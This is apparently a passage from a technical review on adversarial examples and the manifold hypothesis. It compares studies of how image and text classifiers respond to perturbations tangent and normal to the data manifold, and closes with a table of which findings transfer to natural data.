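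The second of these numbers matters most for the synthetic findings because images hardly vary along the last 500 components, yet short steps in those directions are enough to ruin the network's accuracy. Frozen first-layer weights are an unlikely cause of this sensitivity, since the network is convolutional. The evidence for adversarially trained networks is unclear. Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% with 1,000 components, but their text assigns the lower one to the components with the least variance, which contradicts the heading above it.

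### Why the studies disagree

Part of the conflict comes from the perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, the latent attacks could change each latent factor by up to 0.1 and the pixel attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, but there is no basis for treating these limits as equivalent. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the latent factors can produce a large change in the image. So a higher success rate for one attack shows only that its budget was larger.

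The principal-component attacks have equal budgets, and the choice of measure explains most of the disagreement between their results. Xiao and colleagues compare 500 directions with 500 others, whereas Shamir and colleagues compare 128 tangent directions with the remaining 2,944. A network can be more sensitive to a single direction along the data than to a single direction across it, even though the directions across the data have a larger combined effect because there are so many of them.

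Suppose that the squared gradient averages 3 units in each of 100 tangent directions and 1 unit in each of the other 2,972. The tangent directions then account for only 9% of the gradient's squared length. An attack confined to them has to be 3.3 times as long as an unrestricted one, while an attack confined to the normal directions has to be only 1.05 times as long. The network therefore looks more fragile along the manifold if we compare equal numbers of tangent and normal directions, but more fragile off it if we compare all of them.

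The remaining disagreement comes from how the manifold was estimated. On CIFAR-10, the network was slightly less sensitive to the autoencoder's tangent directions than to random ones, but more sensitive to the leading principal components than to the last ones. These results are compatible if the network is most sensitive to the roughly 2,000 components in between, or if the autoencoder's tangents are wrong. Neither study can rule out either possibility.

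*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compares perturbations using another definition of structure. It treats a CIFAR-10 image as a matrix of brightness values, in which a few row and column patterns make up most of each image. The networks amplified perturbations that added new patterns more than perturbations of equal energy that stayed within the existing ones. This resembles greater sensitivity off the manifold, but the patterns belong to a single image, whereas a data manifold describes how images differ from one another.

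### Gradients on natural images

Gradients need no perturbation budget, but Bordt and colleagues had to estimate the tangents for their more complex images.

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, could calculate tangent spaces exactly. They study attacks that reconstruct a person's face from a face-recognition network by searching the latent factors of a face generator. Every image in the search comes from the generator, so the generator's Jacobian gives the true tangent space. On both low- and high-resolution faces, the fraction of the network's loss gradient that lay in the tangent space was only slightly above the random baseline. It stayed low throughout the search, even as the network came to classify the images as the target person with high confidence.

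This agrees with the small excess over chance that Bordt and colleagues measured. However, the tangents are those of the generator's surface, and the generator and the recognition network were trained on faces of different people. If the two sets of faces lie on somewhat different surfaces, the measurement understates how well the gradient follows the recognition network's own data.

The number of classes also limits what a gradient measurement can find. Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Manifold Learning*, use the fact that a classifier's probabilities for C classes always add up to one. At any input, the probabilities can therefore respond to at most C − 1 independent directions, which for MNIST is 9 out of 784. In an example the paper reproduces from earlier work, moving an image along the other directions made it increasingly noisy without changing the network's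 prediction. A network can be fragile in the normal space and still be insensitive to nearly all of it at any one point. The measurements test how the few sensitive directions are oriented.

*Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* tracks the Jacobian's orientation while a convolutional network trains, using the Jacobian of the output with respect to each layer's activations instead of the network's inputs. Over 100 passes through CIFAR-10, this Jacobian became concentrated in the leading principal components of that layer's activations. The theory for subspaces predicts this, with a layer's activations in place of the inputs.

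Capturing the Jacobian still took substantially more components than capturing the activations. The paper gives two reasons. First, the weights reflect activations from all of training, while the components describe only the current ones. Second, the layers above can give heavy weight to components with little variance. What remains of the initial weights may add to the gap. The measurement doesn't separate these causes. It also reports shares of variance, so the Jacobian could become better aligned without its normal part shrinking.

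### Networks trained to be robust

Srinivas and colleagues ask why the input gradients of robust networks look like recognisable objects while those of ordinary networks look like noise. They report that networks trained with a gradient penalty, random noise or adversarial examples were more robust off the estimated manifold than on it. The larger this difference was, the more the gradients resembled those of a generative model.

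None of these training methods treats tangent and normal directions differently. The slopes in these directions differ because, as with weight decay in the linear model, the classification loss maintains only the slopes needed to fit the data. Srinivas and colleagues also describe a regime of excessive robustness, which in the linear model corresponds to a penalty so strong that the tangent weights no longer fit the labels.

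They argue that the useful directions are a subset of the tangent directions. If cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds, changing the background moves an image along the data manifold without affecting the label. The best classifier ignores the background, so its gradient should lie on what they call the signal manifold, the part of the image that carries the label. They prove this for Bayes-optimal classifiers, but the result can't extend to classes on separate manifolds. For the concentric spheres with a little noise, symmetry makes the best classifier depend only on the radius, so its gradient is entirely normal to the spheres.

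*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* studies the network's own version of the data manifold, so it doesn't need to estimate the real one. This version, called a perceptual manifold, is the set of all inputs that the network assigns to a given class with probability at least 0.9. Running the network on an input shows whether it belongs to the set. The choice of threshold affects comparisons between networks. On CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, ordinary networks often give the correct class a probability of 0.95 or more, but robust networks typically give it 0.6 to 0.7, so many of these images fall outside the robust networks' perceptual manifolds.

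### Text classifiers

Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, apply the subspace theory to IMDB film reviews, which a network classifies as positive or negative. Each review is shortened or padded to 500 words, with 64 numbers per word, so the input has 32,000 dimensions. About 4,000 principal components account for 95% of the variance, and 6,000 for nearly all of it.

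The review data comes closer to lying in an exact subspace than CIFAR-10 does, partly for reasons unrelated to language. Padding fills the unused positions of short reviews with the same values. The standard training set also has only 25,000 reviews, which can't span 32,000 dimensions. If the word vectors are fixed and the first layer is fully connected, that layer's weights therefore keep their initial values along at least 7,000 directions, whatever the reviews contain.

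Melamed and Caruana prove that, as a consequence, two-layer ReLU networks that start from independent random weights and train on data from the same subspace have almost uncorrelated normal gradients at any point in it. The cosine of the angle between two such gradients is of order 1/√(d − k), or about 0.006 with 26,000 normal directions. The random initial weights give no similar reason to expect differences in the parts of the gradient that training determines.

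They turn this into a method for explaining a network's decisions. They train several additional networks and compare the gradients for each word of a review. The method discards words with very large gradients, because the theory predicts large gradients normal to the data manifold, and then picks the ten words whose gradients agree most across the networks. For a negative review, the words with the largest gradients had little to do with the verdict, while the method chose phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". In a malicious PowerShell script, it picked out the commands that download, decode and run hidden code.

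These examples are plausible, but they test the theory only indirectly. Agreement between networks would filter out any random variation, whether or not it came from normal directions. Comparing word by word also weakens the signal, because two random vectors of 64 numbers have an average absolute cosine of about 0.10. Melamed and Caruana don't measure whether the normal gradients of their trained classifiers are as large and as uncorrelated as the theorem predicts.

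Text differs from images in a more basic way. Words come from a finite vocabulary, so the possible inputs are isolated points, like those of the hidden manifold model with a sign function. An attacker who can only type cannot take a small step normal to the data manifold. Schuster and colleagues, whom Melamed and Caruana cite, fooled code models by changing parts of a program that don't affect what it does, such as variable names, which moves from one valid input to another. Sensitivity in normal directions still distorts gradient-based explanations, and it would matter if an attacker could alter the word vectors directly. The same is true of large language models, which also use a fixed vocabulary. But we can infer little from experiments on two task-specific classifiers about how those models respond between the points.

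### Which findings transfer

In the table, "mixed" means that the results conflict or that chance or another mechanism could explain them. "Untested" means that no natural-data study discussed here measures the effect.

| Finding on constructed data | Nearest test on natural data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in directions without data keep their initial values | He and colleagues changed the weights along the emptiest direction of MNIST without affecting the output for its images; Melamed and Caruana found nearly empty directions in padded reviews | Supported for fully connected layers, where variance is close to zero |
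| Networks respond to steps in directions with almost no data | Xiao and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92% to 22% using the last 500 components | Supported, though the cause is unknown |
| Trained gradients are more tangent than random vectors | Bordt and colleagues on six datasets; Peng and colleagues on faces | Supported, with a small effect |
| Normal attacks are shorter than tangent attacks | Shamir and colleagues on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Mixed: true of the lengths, but mostly explained by the number of directions |
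| Robustness falls as codimension rises | Haldar and colleagues with grey borders and higher resolutions | Mixed |
| Smaller initial weights or weight decay reduce the normal response | Melamed and colleagues on MNIST projected onto 32 components | Untested on unprojected images |
| Adam and similar optimisers add to the normal response | Ma and colleagues on seven image datasets | Mixed: less robust networks, but no measurement of normal gradients |
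| Training with noise flattens the normal response | Srinivas and colleagues found greater robustness off the estimated manifold; noise gave weaker protection on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on Squiggles | Mixed |
| Training on the manifold doesn't protect against pixel attacks | Lin and colleagues on redrawn photographs; Xiao and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Supported |
| Training on on-manifold attacks improves accuracy | Gains on redrawn photographs, EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA; a loss on CIFAR-10 | Mixed |
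| Errors on the manifold are rare for accurate networks and mostly hard cases | Latent attacks on photographs succeeded almost always, but nobody could recompute the labels | Mixed |
| Networks with different initial weights have unrelated normal gradients | Melamed and Caruana used the prediction to select words | Untested directly |
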